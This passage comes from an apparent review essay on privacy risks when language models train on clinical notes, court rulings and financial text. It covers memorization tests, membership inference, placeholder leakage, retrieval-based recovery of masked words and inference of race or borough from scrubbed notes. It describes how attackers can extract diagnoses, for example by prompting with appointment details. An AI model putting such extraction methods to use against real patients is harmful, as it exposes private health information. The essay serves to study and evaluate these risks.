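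The much lower rates that Furukawa and Oprea found may be more typical of fine-tuning on customer conversations. In their data, personal details came up incidentally, and each invented patient appeared in fewer than three conversations on average. Business emails, by contrast, tend to repeat the same addresses and signatures.

Furukawa and Oprea also fine-tuned models on scrubbed versions of the conversations. They report how useful those models remained, but not how many identifiers an attacker could extract from them. Lukas and colleagues' results are therefore still the most direct evidence on that question, and none of these attacks on models trained on raw text contradicts them.

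### Invented names in real clinical notes

In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) replaced the name placeholders in MIMIC-III's notes with random names from US population data and trained BERT on those notes. If the model could link a name to the patient's illness, it must have retained the link from the notes.

In one test, a model was given a patient's name and ranked thousands of possible conditions. The AUC is the chance that a condition the patient has ranks above one the patient doesn't have. A program that gives every patient the same ranking can score high on this measure, unlike on an AUC that compares patients with each other. On diagnosis codes, ranking conditions by how common they are scored 0.926 and the model scored 0.614, so anything it had learned about the name was of no practical use.

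In a further test that supports this, Lehman and colleagues trained a small classifier on BERT's internal representation of a sentence linking a patient to a condition. The classifier did slightly better without the patient's name (AUC 0.932) than with it (0.917). They also tried to detect whether a name had appeared in the training notes. This gave an AUC of 0.508, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.498 for the original BERT, which had never seen the notes.

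Only 0.3% of sentences in MIMIC-III mention a patient's last name, which makes it an easy case for privacy, so Lehman and colleagues built harder versions. Putting the patient's name at the start of every sentence made little difference. But when they trained BERT only on short sentences of the form "Mr. [name] is a patient with [condition]", it began to retain names. Given a first name, it could pick out last names that appeared in its training data with an AUC of 0.733. Its ranking of conditions was still less accurate than ranking them by overall frequency.

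The notes in the experiment contained names, so it tested whether one kind of model retains names that appear rarely in its training data. It does not prove that models trained on de-identified notes are safe. BERT is also small by current standards, and Lehman and colleagues warned that larger models might leak more.

### What an appointment reminder can unlock

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, continued the training of a much larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, on identified notes with real names. The 378,035 notes, about a billion tokens, came from 26,948 patients of 192 small family practices in the United States. To study the worst harms, the researchers included only patients with at least one of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, HIV and abortion.

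They then varied what the attacker knows. At the lowest level, the attacker knows only public facts, which are age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children. Higher levels add the patient's name and then part of their medication list. At another level, the attacker knows the patient's name and date of birth, along with the date, doctor's name and practice location for the latest appointment. Billing staff would have this information, as would anyone who saw an appointment reminder. The model writes a note from these details, and GPT-5 judges whether the note discloses the diagnosis.

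A correct diagnosis doesn't prove that the model remembers the patient. It might have inferred the diagnosis from the patient's age and sex, or from a drug on the medication list. To separate memory from inference, Ronaghi and colleagues assembled 400 patients for each diagnosis, in four groups of 100:

| | Has the diagnosis | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in the training data | 100 patients | 100 patients |
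| Notes not in the training data | 100 patients | 100 patients |

They matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes. The model can make inferences about patients in either group, but it could have memorized details only about those in its training data. Subtracting one group's AUC from the other's removes what inference contributes to both, including any contribution from medical knowledge the model learned from other people's notes.

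Comparing similar patients under a single model approximates comparing a model trained with Solberg's notes to one trained without them. The researchers use this approximation because training a large model twice for every patient would be far too expensive.

Averaged over the six diagnoses, the results were as follows. The AUC for untrained patients is the trained patients' AUC minus the gap.

| What the attacker knows | AUC, trained patients | AUC, untrained patients | Gap |
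|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| Public facts and name | 0.568 | 0.548 | 0.020 |
| Public facts, name and medications | 0.593 | 0.569 | 0.024 |
| Appointment details | 0.739 | 0.516 | 0.223 |

With only public facts, the model did barely better than guessing, whether or not it had trained on the patient's notes. Medications helped a little, mostly through inference. Appointment details helped much more, almost entirely through memory. These details contain hardly any medical information, so the model stayed close to chance for patients whose notes it had not trained on. For patients whose notes it had trained on, it beat guessing by 0.239, of which 0.223 came from that training.

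The format of the notes probably explains this. Each note begins with the appointment details, followed by the reason for the visit, so an attacker who enters those details reproduces the opening of a real note, and the model continues from there. With this prompt, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one passage of 30 or more tokens copied from the patient's own record. These notes drew on an average of 2.8 notes written by the patient's doctors, although the attacker had the details of only one visit.

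Copied text does not always disclose private information. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 36% of the copied tokens were standard phrases, such as lists of symptoms that the patient doesn't have. About 45% of the copied passages also occurred in other patients' notes, some in those of more than 8,000 patients. But doctors often paste text from one visit's note into the next, which gives the model several copies of the same private facts. Of the passages that were revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5% occurred in more than one of that patient's notes.

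The averages combine very different results for different diagnoses. With appointment details, the AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, but only 0.58 for depression. The researchers calculated these figures only from generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, so they don't measure how often the model would mention it without being asked.

When the model did disclose HIV under these conditions, it was right every time. This is limited evidence of its accuracy, because nearly half of the test patients had HIV, compared with about 1% of the patients in the training data. Suppose the model disclosed HIV for half of the patients who have it and wrongly for 1% of those who don't. In a population where 1% have HIV, only about a third of its disclosures would be correct. A test with roughly 100 HIV-negative patients could easily miss a 1% error rate.

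The matching leaves out other characteristics, such as the patient's region or practice, which may explain part of the gap. But a gap this large, which appears only when the prompt resembles the start of a training note, is hard to explain without memorization.

The implications of these results for sanitized notes are less certain. Safe Harbor would remove most of the appointment details, namely the patient's name, the exact dates and the location of the practice. The remaining training text would not connect Solberg's name to her illness, except where the scrubber missed something. A model trained on that text might still retain the scrubbed note and complete it for someone who knew enough of its medical content.

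Ronaghi and colleagues did not train a model on sanitized data. They imitated name redaction by leaving names out of prompts, which is different from leaving them out of the training data. They acknowledge that their results may overstate the risk for hospitals that de-identify records before training. They also cite evidence that scrubbers work less well for some demographic groups, so any remaining risk would be higher for those groups.

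### What models retain from de-identified records

Membership inference can work without names in the training text. In *De-identification is not enough*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) trained a program to assign diagnosis codes to 8,066 de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. Their attack distinguished summaries in the training data from others with an AUC of 0.79. At its best setting, its true positive rate was 47 percentage points higher than its false positive rate. Halving the number of training summaries and cutting their length to 1,500 tokens reduced this gap to 36 points but made the program less accurate.

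The attacker must already have the patient's note. They scrub it the way the hospital did and check whether the model responds to the scrubbed note as it does to training text. If the model trained on ordinary admissions, the attacker learns nothing new, since the note already shows that the patient was in the hospital. The result matters if being in the training data is itself sensitive, for example because everyone in it took part in a study of addiction.

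Vakili and Dalianis found that membership inference worked about equally well on models trained with real names and models trained with pseudonyms. They concluded that the attack can't detect the benefit of replacing names. Sarkar and colleagues later took the same result instead as evidence that replacing names doesn't protect a record from the attack.

Both readings are correct, because a model can retain the text of a record without retaining the patient's name. Scrubbing did weaken the attack on the court cases, lowering the AUC from 0.96 to 0.82. Names and dates may make up more of a sentence in a court ruling than of a long clinical note, so removing them would take away more of what makes the text recognizable.

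In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (November 2026), Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues found much weaker retention. They trained small GPT-2-style models with 49.5 million parameters on the records of 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV. The records were sequences of coded events, such as diagnoses, drugs and test results, with no free text. The models had a vocabulary of only 4,509 medical tokens and no earlier training on web text, so they are a rare example of models that learned only from de-identified data.

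In the first test, a model received up to 400 events from a patient's history and predicted the next 100. Longer histories improved its predictions almost equally for patients in the training data and for other patients. The gap was at most 0.7 percentage points.

They then chose patients with depression and gave the model just enough of each history to distinguish it from every other in the training data, leaving out the depression diagnosis. At the checkpoint with the best predictions, the model produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of its continuations for patients it was trained on and 16.8% for others. The researchers caution that the short prompts may have given the model too little information, and that the diagnosis often comes much later in a patient's history.

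In their most sensitive test, they assigned each patient a random label, A or B, and placed it at the end of the record. Like a random record number, the label cannot be inferred, so a model can recover it only from memory. The AUC for patients in the training data rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549 later, while for other patients it stayed at 0.5. The model had retained something about individual patients, but its predictions for any one of them were rarely confident.

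To check that the test could detect strong memory, Stibbe and colleagues overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients. It recovered their labels almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. The full model's low score therefore reflects weak retention rather than an insensitive test. That result doesn't show that a model with billions of parameters would retain equally little, or that long passages of free text are as hard to retain as coded events. The test also requires adding the labels before training, so a hospital can't use it on a model it has already trained.

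## What placeholders reveal and how models fill them

A placeholder adds text that the original did not contain, and this text may show a reader what kind of word is missing. A model that trains on millions of placeholders also learns where they tend to occur. How much a reader or a model can learn depends on the placeholder's design.

### What a mark gives away

Suppose Ingrid Solberg's note also contains the sentence "Solberg called Dr. Reyes from Duluth, and Reyes told Solberg to come in." A scrubber could mark the five gaps in different ways:

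| Design | Sanitized sentence | Shows type | Shows length | Shows which gaps match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare mask | [MASK] called Dr. [MASK] from [MASK], and [MASK] told [MASK] to come in. | No | No | No |
| Black bar | ███████ called Dr. █████ from ██████, and █████ told ███████ to come in. | No | Yes | Partly |
| Typed tag | [NAME] called Dr. [NAME] from [CITY], and [NAME] told [NAME] to come in. | Yes | No | No |
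| Numbered tag | [NAME-1] called Dr. [NAME-2] from [CITY-1], and [NAME-2] told [NAME-1] to come in. | Yes | No | Within the note |
| Consistent pseudonym | Patient-4417 called Dr. Staff-209 from City-12, and Staff-209 told Patient-4417 to come in. | Yes | No | In every note |

Every kind of placeholder shows that something was removed. Realistic substitutes hide the removal, unless they clash with the rest of the text. Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis (2024), in *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models*, give the example of a Swedish note about a skiing trip whose destination was replaced with Kluk, which a reader who knows Swedish geography would recognize as an unlikely place to ski. A scrubber can also delete the whole sentence, which leaves no gap to fill but also removes the clinical content.

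Typed tags often add little to what the surrounding text reveals, because the word after "Dr." is almost certainly a name anyway. More specific tags add more. Landes and colleagues list the tags in MIMIC-III, which include separate tags for male and female first names and a holiday tag that narrows a date from 365 possible days to perhaps a dozen.

A placeholder's length can be just as informative. "Minneapolis", "Rochester" and "Bloomington" are too long for a six-letter gap in a note from Minnesota, but "Duluth" fits. Replacing each missing token with a [MASK] token also reveals length, but less precisely.

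Bare masks don't show who told whom to come in. A human reader would guess that the doctor told the patient, but a model can get such things wrong. In one Polish court case, the smaller gap-filling model that Charpentier and Lison tested gave the name Jan Klimczak both to the applicant and to the official representing the government against him, an error that numbered tags would have ruled out.

Matching placeholders matter most when they link separate documents. In the earlier example of the five districts, a diagnosis made the best guess right 50% of the time, and adding an occupation raised this to 80%. If those clues are in separate notes, a reader can combine them only if both notes use the same label, such as Patient-4417. A third independent clue of the same strength, in another note with that label, would raise the figure to 64/68, or 94%. If the notes have only [MASK], the reader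 doesn't know that they concern one person, and the best guess for each note is still right 50% of the time.

A bare mask gives no such protection within a single note, since nearly everything in it is about the same patient. It can also fail across notes if their content links them, as when two notes describe the same rare operation. Numbering that restarts with each document is a compromise. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), a study of stock-trading models, numbers companies in order of first appearance in each prompt, replacing Tesla with "[company 1]" and its ticker symbol with "[ticker 1]" throughout. "[company 1]" in another prompt may be a different firm, so the label can't be used to combine clues from the two prompts. The "City 50337" experiment, in which a model worked out a city's identity from facts in separate training documents, needed a code that stayed the same in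 all of them.

### What models learn from the marks

The models that Landes and colleagues trained on MIMIC-III filled in missing dates much as they filled in doctors' names. For a missing admission date, the model trained on tags produced "[ - 8 - 00", a mixture of date and tag, and the model trained on substitutes produced "2011 - 9 - 9". That year falls in the range from which the researchers drew their substitutes, so no one can infer the true dates from it.

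Not all the substitutes were random. About a million tags were too vague to match to a list, such as a plain "Name", which in MIMIC-III can stand for a person, a place or a thing. Landes and colleagues had GatorTron, a clinical language model, replace these tags using the rest of the sentence. This could undo the sanitization, because a good model will restore the original word wherever the context determines it. They don't report how often that happened, and nobody could measure it without the raw notes.

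Landes and colleagues expected placeholders to make a model worse at later tasks. To test this, they trained each model further to detect identifiers in 1,304 medical records and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The results were mixed. Averaged over types of identifier, the large RoBERTa model scored 98.4 after training on placeholders and 98.2 after training on substitutes. The large version of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, scored 97.7 with placeholders and 98.0 with substitutes.

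Placeholders may do little harm here because they appear where identifiers would, so predicting them trains a model to locate identifiers but not to name them. If a user rules out the placeholder and takes the model's next most likely answer, any real name must come from the surrounding clues or from other training text.

Substitutes have a different drawback, since they may not resemble real identifiers. Vakili and colleagues describe an earlier Swedish experiment in which a tagger trained on notes with substitutes found only 50% of the identifiers in real notes, while one trained on real notes found 85%. The losses were mainly in locations, care units and full dates.

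Placeholders might also help a model memorize the rest of a document. In *The Devil is in the Prompts*, Dutt (2025) studied RadEdit, a model that generates chest X-rays from written captions. Its training data included MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays and reports in which four underscores replace each removed item. RadEdit starts from random noise and gradually removes it, guided by the caption. For most captions, different starting noise produces a different image, but for a memorized caption the images are nearly identical.

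To find such captions, Dutt measured how strongly each one steers the model:

d = (1/T) Σ ‖ε(xₜ, caption) − ε(xₜ, empty)‖

Here xₜ is the unfinished picture at step t of T, and ε is the noise the model predicts. A high d means the model's predictions with the caption differ greatly from those without one. Dutt treated the top 1% of captions as memorized and then scored their individual tokens. The underscores consistently scored highest. They occur in 21,373 different captions, such as "AP chest compared to ____", where they probably replace the date of an earlier X-ray.

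Dutt concludes that the underscores act as keys to particular training images. The evidence for this is weak. The underscores occur in 21,373 captions, so they can't identify any one picture by themselves, and removing them from the prompt made little difference. The average distance between 50 pictures generated from the same caption was 0.38 with the underscores, and between 0.42 and 0.45 when Dutt deleted them or replaced them with random words or numbers. Dutt takes this to mean that the problem has to be fixed in training. But captions with underscores often compare the X-ray with an earlier one of the same patient, so they tend to contain unusual details, and these details may be the keys instead. Training a second generator on captions without underscores would settle the question, but Dutt used an existing model.

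Even if the marks do aid memorization, the model reproduces the X-ray, not the date that the underscores replaced. Dutt advises curators to vary their marks, which is probably harmless if they choose the symbols at random, but symbols that varied with the type or identity of the missing item would reveal more.

### Searching for the missing words

None of these models could look anything up. Charpentier and Lison built a system that can, to imitate an attacker with access to other documents. It fills a masked document in four steps:

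1. A search program compares the masked document with a database and keeps the 100 most similar documents.
2. The system cuts these into overlapping passages of about 600 characters. For each gap, a second model ranks the passages against the 128 tokens around the gap. Charpentier and Lison trained this model to favor passages that contain the missing string. If "Aachen" is missing from "The applicant was born in the German city of [MASK]", a passage describing Aachen as Germany's westernmost city counts as a good match.
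3. A language model reads the best passages along with the text around the gap and writes a replacement. The smaller model, with 335 million parameters, gets one or two passages. Mistral, with 12 billion, gets ten.
4. The system puts the answer into the document and moves on to another gap, in random order, until none are left. A wrong answer therefore becomes part of the context for later gaps.

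Charpentier and Lison tested four levels of database access. The first had no database. The second had related documents but none of the raw versions of the masked texts. The third added the raw versions of all the texts except the one under attack, and the fourth added that one too. The table shows how often the smaller model restored the exact original words.

| Text | No database | Related documents | Other raw texts added | Original added |
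|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies | 6.3% | 7.6% | 9.6% | 80.1% |
| Court rulings | 0.8% | 11.3% | 14.3% | 66.0% |
| – direct identifiers | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 28.6% |
| – quasi-identifiers | 0.9% | 12.1% | 15.4% | 68.9% |
| Synthetic clinical notes | 18.3% | 18.9% | 42.3% | 90.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, the system can recover up to 80% of masked items, but this figure depends on having the original document in the database. An attacker then only has to find the right document and copy from it, and gains little by doing so because they can already read the original. Without the original in the database, the system recovered less than 10% of the masked items in Wikipedia biographies.

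The fourth level is still a useful check on the system. The search step found a document containing the missing string for 98% to 100% of gaps, so most of the remaining errors arose after the search. In the Polish case, the smaller model named the wrong applicant even though the original ruling was in the database, because it copied the name from a similar case. Mistral recovered 37% of the court items at this level, fewer than the smaller model, and Charpentier and Lison suggest that it gets confused.

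The middle levels are harder to interpret, because "related documents" meant something different for each collection. For the biographies, it meant the rest of English Wikipedia. For the court rulings, it meant 28,569 legal summaries and reports, plus three articles per test case, which Mistral had written from the full ruling. An attacker might well find a news story about a case, but Mistral's articles probably repeat more of the ruling's details than a typical story would. Much of the rise from 0.8% to 11.3% may therefore come from using articles based on text that contained the answers.

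A program had generated the clinical notes from structured patient records, which served as the related documents. These records contained most of the facts, but exact matches barely rose. Charpentier and Lison suspect that the records' format made it hard for the system to retrieve relevant information. The matching method may also be part of the problem, since a passage counts as a good match if it contains the missing string in any context. In their example, a passage about "four objects" would count as a good match when "four" is missing from a sentence about winning four gold medals.

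Without the original, recovery rose most in the clinical notes, from 18.9% to 42.3%, when the system could search the other raw notes. The 298 notes covered 85 patients, so most patients had several, and a place name missing from one was often intact in another. Recovery of cities, states and countries rose from 0.6% to 62.8%. Hospitals face the same problem if they scrub one of Solberg's notes thoroughly but an unscrubbed one leaks.

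The averages also combine very different recovery rates for different kinds of words. In the biographies and the clinical notes, the scrubber masked every name, place, date and number that a standard tagger found. Without a database, the smaller model restored 48% of the plain numbers in the clinical notes and 30% of ordinals such as "first", but only 0.2% of people's names and no place names. In the biographies, it restored 51% of the ordinals and 0.8% of the names. Always guessing "first" might do about as well on ordinals, but Charpentier and Lison don't report that baseline. The 18.3% for clinical notes therefore mostly measures how predictable small numbers are.

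The court rulings are a fairer test because people marked the identifiers by hand and sorted them into direct and quasi-identifiers. Without the original ruling, the smaller model recovered fewer than 1% of the direct identifiers, such as names and application numbers. Theory predicts this, because the rest of a ruling contains almost no information about the application number. Mistral recovered 5.7% when given related documents, possibly because the articles about each case repeated some of these details.

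Quasi-identifiers were easier to recover, but both models matched only between 11% and 15% of them exactly. Even on token recall, which gives partial credit, Mistral scored just under 50%. Charpentier and Lison therefore overstate the result when they write that "most quasi-identifiers can be correctly re-identified" with modest background knowledge.

Some of the correct guesses name people the masks were not mainly meant to protect. Both models correctly named the official who represented Poland in the applicant's case when the database included other rulings, because he appeared in many of them. The smaller model's success rate on names of all kinds rose from 1.3% to 10.1% when it could search other rulings, and names of judges and lawyers may account for much of that increase.

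As with the rulings, the language models may have trained on the unmasked biographies. That would inflate the results at every level, but the first-level result limits how much. At that level, the smaller model had only its memory and the surrounding text, and it recovered 0.8% of the court items, so it could hardly use whatever it remembered of the rulings without a search. The synthetic notes were not public in the same way, but a program generated them following a pattern, and Charpentier and Lison warn that traces of this process may have revealed the patients' identities. Before the system had filled any gaps, a separate model that ranked the 85 patients' names put the right one in its top ten for 57% of notes, compared with 12% expected from random ranking.

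### Naming a masked company

Finance researchers mask text for the opposite reason. They want to know whether a model can predict stock prices from the news, and the easiest way to test this is with old articles. But a model trained on text up to 2023 may have learned from its training data what happened to a company after a 2018 article, in which case it would only appear to forecast. Researchers call this look-ahead bias. If the model can't identify the company, it shouldn't be able to recall the outcome.

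In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023), Glasserman and Lin propose replacing company names. They point out that masking also removes distraction, their term for general knowledge about a company that affects how the model reads a particular headline.

Masking only a company's name can leave other identifying details in the text. *CAME* (2026), a study of revenue forecasts, replaces the name with "Entity X" but keeps exact reporting periods, currency and the size of the company's revenue. *CAME* warns that these details may still identify the firm. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) masks more of its analyst reports. It uses category placeholders to replace the company's name and ticker, the analyst's target price, and any statement that the target has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. The categories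 have to be broad because a placeholder for "target raised" would reveal the answer.

William Mullins and his coauthors developed a more thorough method called entity neutering. One language model masks identifying terms and rewrites the text, and a second tries to name the company. These steps repeat until the second model fails. Across more than 500,000 news articles neutered this way, ChatGPT and other models identified the company no more often than chance. When the models couldn't identify the company, the neutered and raw versions of the article received the same sentiment rating more than 90% of the time.

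The method did much worse on earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) applied it to transcripts from 2006 to 2023 and asked GPT-4o for the company, quarter and year. It named the company in 100% of the calls by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in at least 85% of those by Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia and Tesla.

These figures have no baseline. A model that answers "Apple" whenever a neutered text sounds like a large technology company would score 100% on Apple's calls. But such guessing can't explain the results for less famous firms. Random guessing among thousands of firms would almost never succeed, yet in the April 2025 version of the study, Lopez-Lira and colleagues report that GPT-4o named 66% of large companies, 40% of medium-sized ones and 32% of small ones.

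One call transcript, from the furniture company Ethan Allen, shows how this is possible. Placeholders such as "number_a", "location_x" and "time_x" replaced every figure, place and date, but GPT-4o named the company and dated the call to the first quarter of 2018. The text still mentioned wholesale backlogs, a retail division and "design centers", which suggest a furniture maker with its own showrooms. It also referred to a change in the tax laws, and the United States had cut its corporate tax rate at the start of 2018. Few calls would contain all of these details, although none of them identifies the call on its own.

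Dates were harder to recover than names. GPT-4o gave the right quarter and year for 93% of Apple's calls but only 2% of Meta's, although it got the year right for 73% of Meta's. Picking quarters at random would have given about 18% for Meta, so GPT-4o and the researchers were probably counting quarters differently.

One likely reason neutering works on news but not on earnings calls is that news articles are shorter. A short article may lose all its distinguishing features. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a failing retailer and a profitable technology firm that each announce 10,000 layoffs. Masking turns both announcements into "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", so no model could tell them apart. An earnings call has many more clues, and each one rules out more companies.

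The checking step may also matter, since entity neutering is supposed to continue until a second model fails to name the company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues adapted the masking prompt, but any transcript that GPT-4o could still identify must have been checked less strictly or not at all.

The results also depend on what the model already knew. Earnings calls are public, and all of these took place before GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. GPT-4o may have trained on the raw transcripts or on news about them, much like Charpentier and Lison's system when its database included the original. The lower scores for small companies fit this explanation, since less is written about them. Testing GPT-4o on calls from after October 2023 would help separate memory of a call from knowledge of how a company usually talks. A hospital's unpublished notes have no public copy, so these figures are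 a poor guide to how often a model would name a patient.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of masked news. It masked names, tickers, people, dates and price movements in news about S&P 500 companies, and had models choose the right company from four. All four candidates came from the same sector and size group, so knowing that a masked firm was a large bank would not help. The wrong candidates also had similar amounts of news coverage. Otherwise, a program that looked only at the amount of coverage would have been right 36% of the time, because the true company always has news. Matching the coverage reduced that to 28%.

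Across 400 cases, commercial models chose the right company 62% to 74% of the time. Laya, a model with publicly available parameters, was right 32% of the time, which is too close to the baseline to show that it recognized anything. The commercial models' vendors don't disclose their training data, and they released all of these models after the period the news covers, so some of the models may have trained on the same news in raw form.

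A model can recognize a company without remembering what its shares did next. Dehkordi and colleagues found that restoring the names did not improve the best recognizer's predictions. They also found that Laya, like the commercial models, had some success predicting the overnight price change but none predicting the change after the market opened. The commercial models predicted less well in the final test period than in the earlier ones. The researchers say that none of this directly tests memorization, and they have registered a further test on news published after the models' release.

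Comparing predictions from raw and masked text doesn't reliably measure look-ahead bias either. Some of the difference comes from useful information that masking removes. Wu and colleagues found that raw transcripts predicted credit rating cuts better than masked ones even for calls after the model's training data ended, when it could not have memorized the outcome. Mullins treats the difference as an upper limit on the bias, but if a model still recognizes the company behind the mask, both predictions may draw on memory, and the difference could be smaller than the bias.

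## Inferring patients' attributes and identities from de-identified notes

A de-identified hospital note still contains the diagnosis, the drugs and the doctor's wording, even if a reader can't fill in anything that was removed. A model can learn how these details vary with where patients live or how they pay. Jiang and colleagues measured how well a model could predict such attributes from real notes, and then tried to use its predictions to find the patients in a database.

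### Six attributes from New York notes

The researchers collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients from NYU Langone, a large academic hospital in New York. They de-identified the notes with Philter, an open-source program, and fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT to predict each of six attributes. This version of BERT had 110 million parameters and had been trained only on general text, so its earlier training could not have included clinical notes. The researchers used 80% of the patients for training, 10% for choosing the best version of each model and 10% for testing. They put all of a patient's notes in the same group, so no model could succeed by recognizing a patient from training.

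Safe Harbor does not require a hospital to remove all six attributes. The table compares them with the rule as HHS explains it in *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*.

| Attribute | Possible values | Does Safe Harbor remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | No |
| Year of the note | 10 (2012 to 2021) | No |
| Insurance | 2 (public or private) | No |
| Month of the note | 12 | Yes |
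| Borough | 6 (five boroughs and "others") | Yes, but part of the ZIP code may stay |
| Income of the ZIP code | 2 (above or below the median) | Not listed, but derived from the ZIP code |

A model that predicts sex, year or type of insurance therefore doesn't recover anything the rule was meant to hide. Income is a borderline case, because HHS forbids releasing anything derived from a listed identifier, such as initials taken from a patient's name, but doesn't discuss a derivative as coarse as "above the median".

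New York's boroughs are counties, so a hospital has to remove their names. But it is usually allowed to keep the first three digits of a ZIP code, and in New York those digits usually identify the borough. For example, 103 is Staten Island and 104 is the Bronx. Of the six attributes, the month is the only one the rule clearly hides.

All six models beat a uniform guess, even with 1,000 training notes, and they improved with more notes. Scrubbing lowered the AUC for predicting a patient's borough only from 0.828 to 0.784, and Jiang and colleagues call the two figures "startlingly close".

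However, the raw score is surprisingly low, since a model given every patient's address should score almost 1. Either most of the raw notes don't give the address, or it often falls outside the 512 tokens that BERT can process at a time. The gap may be small mainly because the scrubber had little to remove.

These models learned from more than sanitized text, because the researchers labeled each scrubbed training note with the correct borough or month from the hospital's records. A model trained on the scrubbed notes without labels might learn that certain illnesses and phrases occur together, but it could not associate them with Brooklyn unless it had learned that connection elsewhere. The experiment therefore measures how much information about the borough remains in the notes, and an attacker needs labeled examples to use it.

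### What the scrubber left behind

Some of that information may come from identifiers that scrubbing missed rather than from the notes' medical content. In *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)*, Norgeot, Muenzen and colleagues (2020) tested Philter on 2,000 hand-marked notes from their hospital, the University of California, San Francisco. Philter found 99.46% of the words in identifiers, while two older scrubbers found 95.30% and 85.10%.

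Jiang and colleagues don't report how well Philter did on the New York notes, and scrubbers can do much worse on notes from a new source. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained scrubber that found only 39% of the names in another collection's nursing notes, where dictionary-based tools found 97%. Philter relies mostly on rules and word lists, so it may do better than trained scrubbers on new notes. *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification*, which compares six scrubbers on four collections of notes, found that Philter was better at removing names and contact details than the other categories, which include addresses. In San Francisco, its most common misses included the addresses and locations of doctors and clinics, and a clinic's location is a good clue to where its patients live.

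Measured recall can also be too high because the people who mark the test notes miss some identifiers. A second annotator who checked the San Francisco notes found an average of 39 more identifying words per 500 notes. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that a language model with instructions tailored to one hospital found identifiers that both the scrubbers and the human annotators had missed.

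Even so, missed identifiers probably explain only a small part of the borough result. Deleting everything Philter found lowered the AUC by 0.044. The identifiers it missed would have to be much more informative than the ones it found to account for most of the remaining 0.284 above chance.

Clues that Philter leaves in on purpose may matter more. Under their reading of Safe Harbor, Norgeot and colleagues treat a year on its own, a season and any age under 90 as safe to keep. A model can read "2016" directly from some notes, and the word "winter" narrows down the month.

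Philter's placeholders may also reveal what was removed. Philter replaces each removed word with asterisks of the same length, so "John Smith" becomes four asterisks, a space and five more. The names of New York City's five boroughs would each leave a different pattern, so eight asterisks after "lives in" could identify Brooklyn as well as the name would. Similarly, in a date such as 12/4, two characters before the slash mean October, November or December, unless the hospital writes months with a leading zero. Jiang and colleagues don't say whether they kept this format. They could test its effect by replacing every run of asterisks with the same mask and retraining the models.

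The model may also have learned about the hospital rather than the patient. NYU Langone's system has three sites. If each has its own templates and abbreviations, these would show which site a note came from. Patients tend to use a site near home, so the site is a clue to their borough. A hospital could remove much of this clue by standardizing the notes' format, without losing any medical content.

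However, Philter may delete some of the clues that Jiang and colleagues worry about. It keeps only words it has marked as safe, using a list of about 195,000 medical terms and common English words. "Dressage", the hobby in their example, may well be too rare to be on that list.

### Race in redacted nursing notes

A study of race shows more clearly which words carry the information. Safe Harbor allows a patient's race to stay in the record, but in *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed it to see whether models could still predict it. They used nursing notes on 28,032 patients at a Boston hospital, taken from MIMIC-III, and on 29,807 patients at Columbia University's hospital in New York. All the patients described themselves as Black or White.

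The researchers deleted "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White". In the Columbia notes, which had not been de-identified, they also deleted area codes, neighborhoods and hospitals that were proxies for race. They then trained several classifiers to predict each patient's race from the redacted notes. The best one combined two models based on which words occurred in a patient's notes, regardless of order. It reached an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 at Columbia.

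An earlier study of MIMIC notes reached only 0.62, but it grouped all non-White patients together. That made the task harder, because those patients have little in common as a group.

Some of the most useful words were medical. "Sickle", "asthma" and abbreviations for high blood pressure pointed to Black patients, who have these conditions more often. Others were close to explicit labels, such as "Baptist" for Black patients and "Russian" and "kosher" for White ones. A third group reflected how nurses wrote. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" pointed strongly to White patients, although these symptoms are not known to be rarer in Black patients. Adam and colleagues suspect that nurses may overlook them on darker skin. Notes mentioned a husband for 64% of married White women and 50% of married Black women.

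The signal did not depend on a few words. When the researchers removed the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes, the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.73. A hospital that tried to hide race by banning words would therefore have to remove many more than these, including diagnoses.

Adam and colleagues also showed ten of the redacted notes to 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses. This test doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that models can detect race in these notes and human experts can't, because they chose notes on which the model itself would have scored about 50%. It had classified four of the ten correctly and four incorrectly, and its predictions for the other two were uncertain. The model's best AUC also came from using all of a patient's notes together,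 an average of 24 per patient in Boston. The physicians may be worse than the model, but showing that would require testing both on the same material from a random sample of patients.

The same team also tested more directly what a model learns from sanitized text alone. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults, marked a random half as needing a treatment, and simulated doctors who gave it to Black patients less often. They then trained a simple model to predict from the redacted notes who got the treatment, without giving it any information about race. When the simulated doctors treated 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients, the model recommended the treatment to Black patients about 3 percentage points less often. When the doctors' gap was 30 points, the model's gap was almost 10 points.

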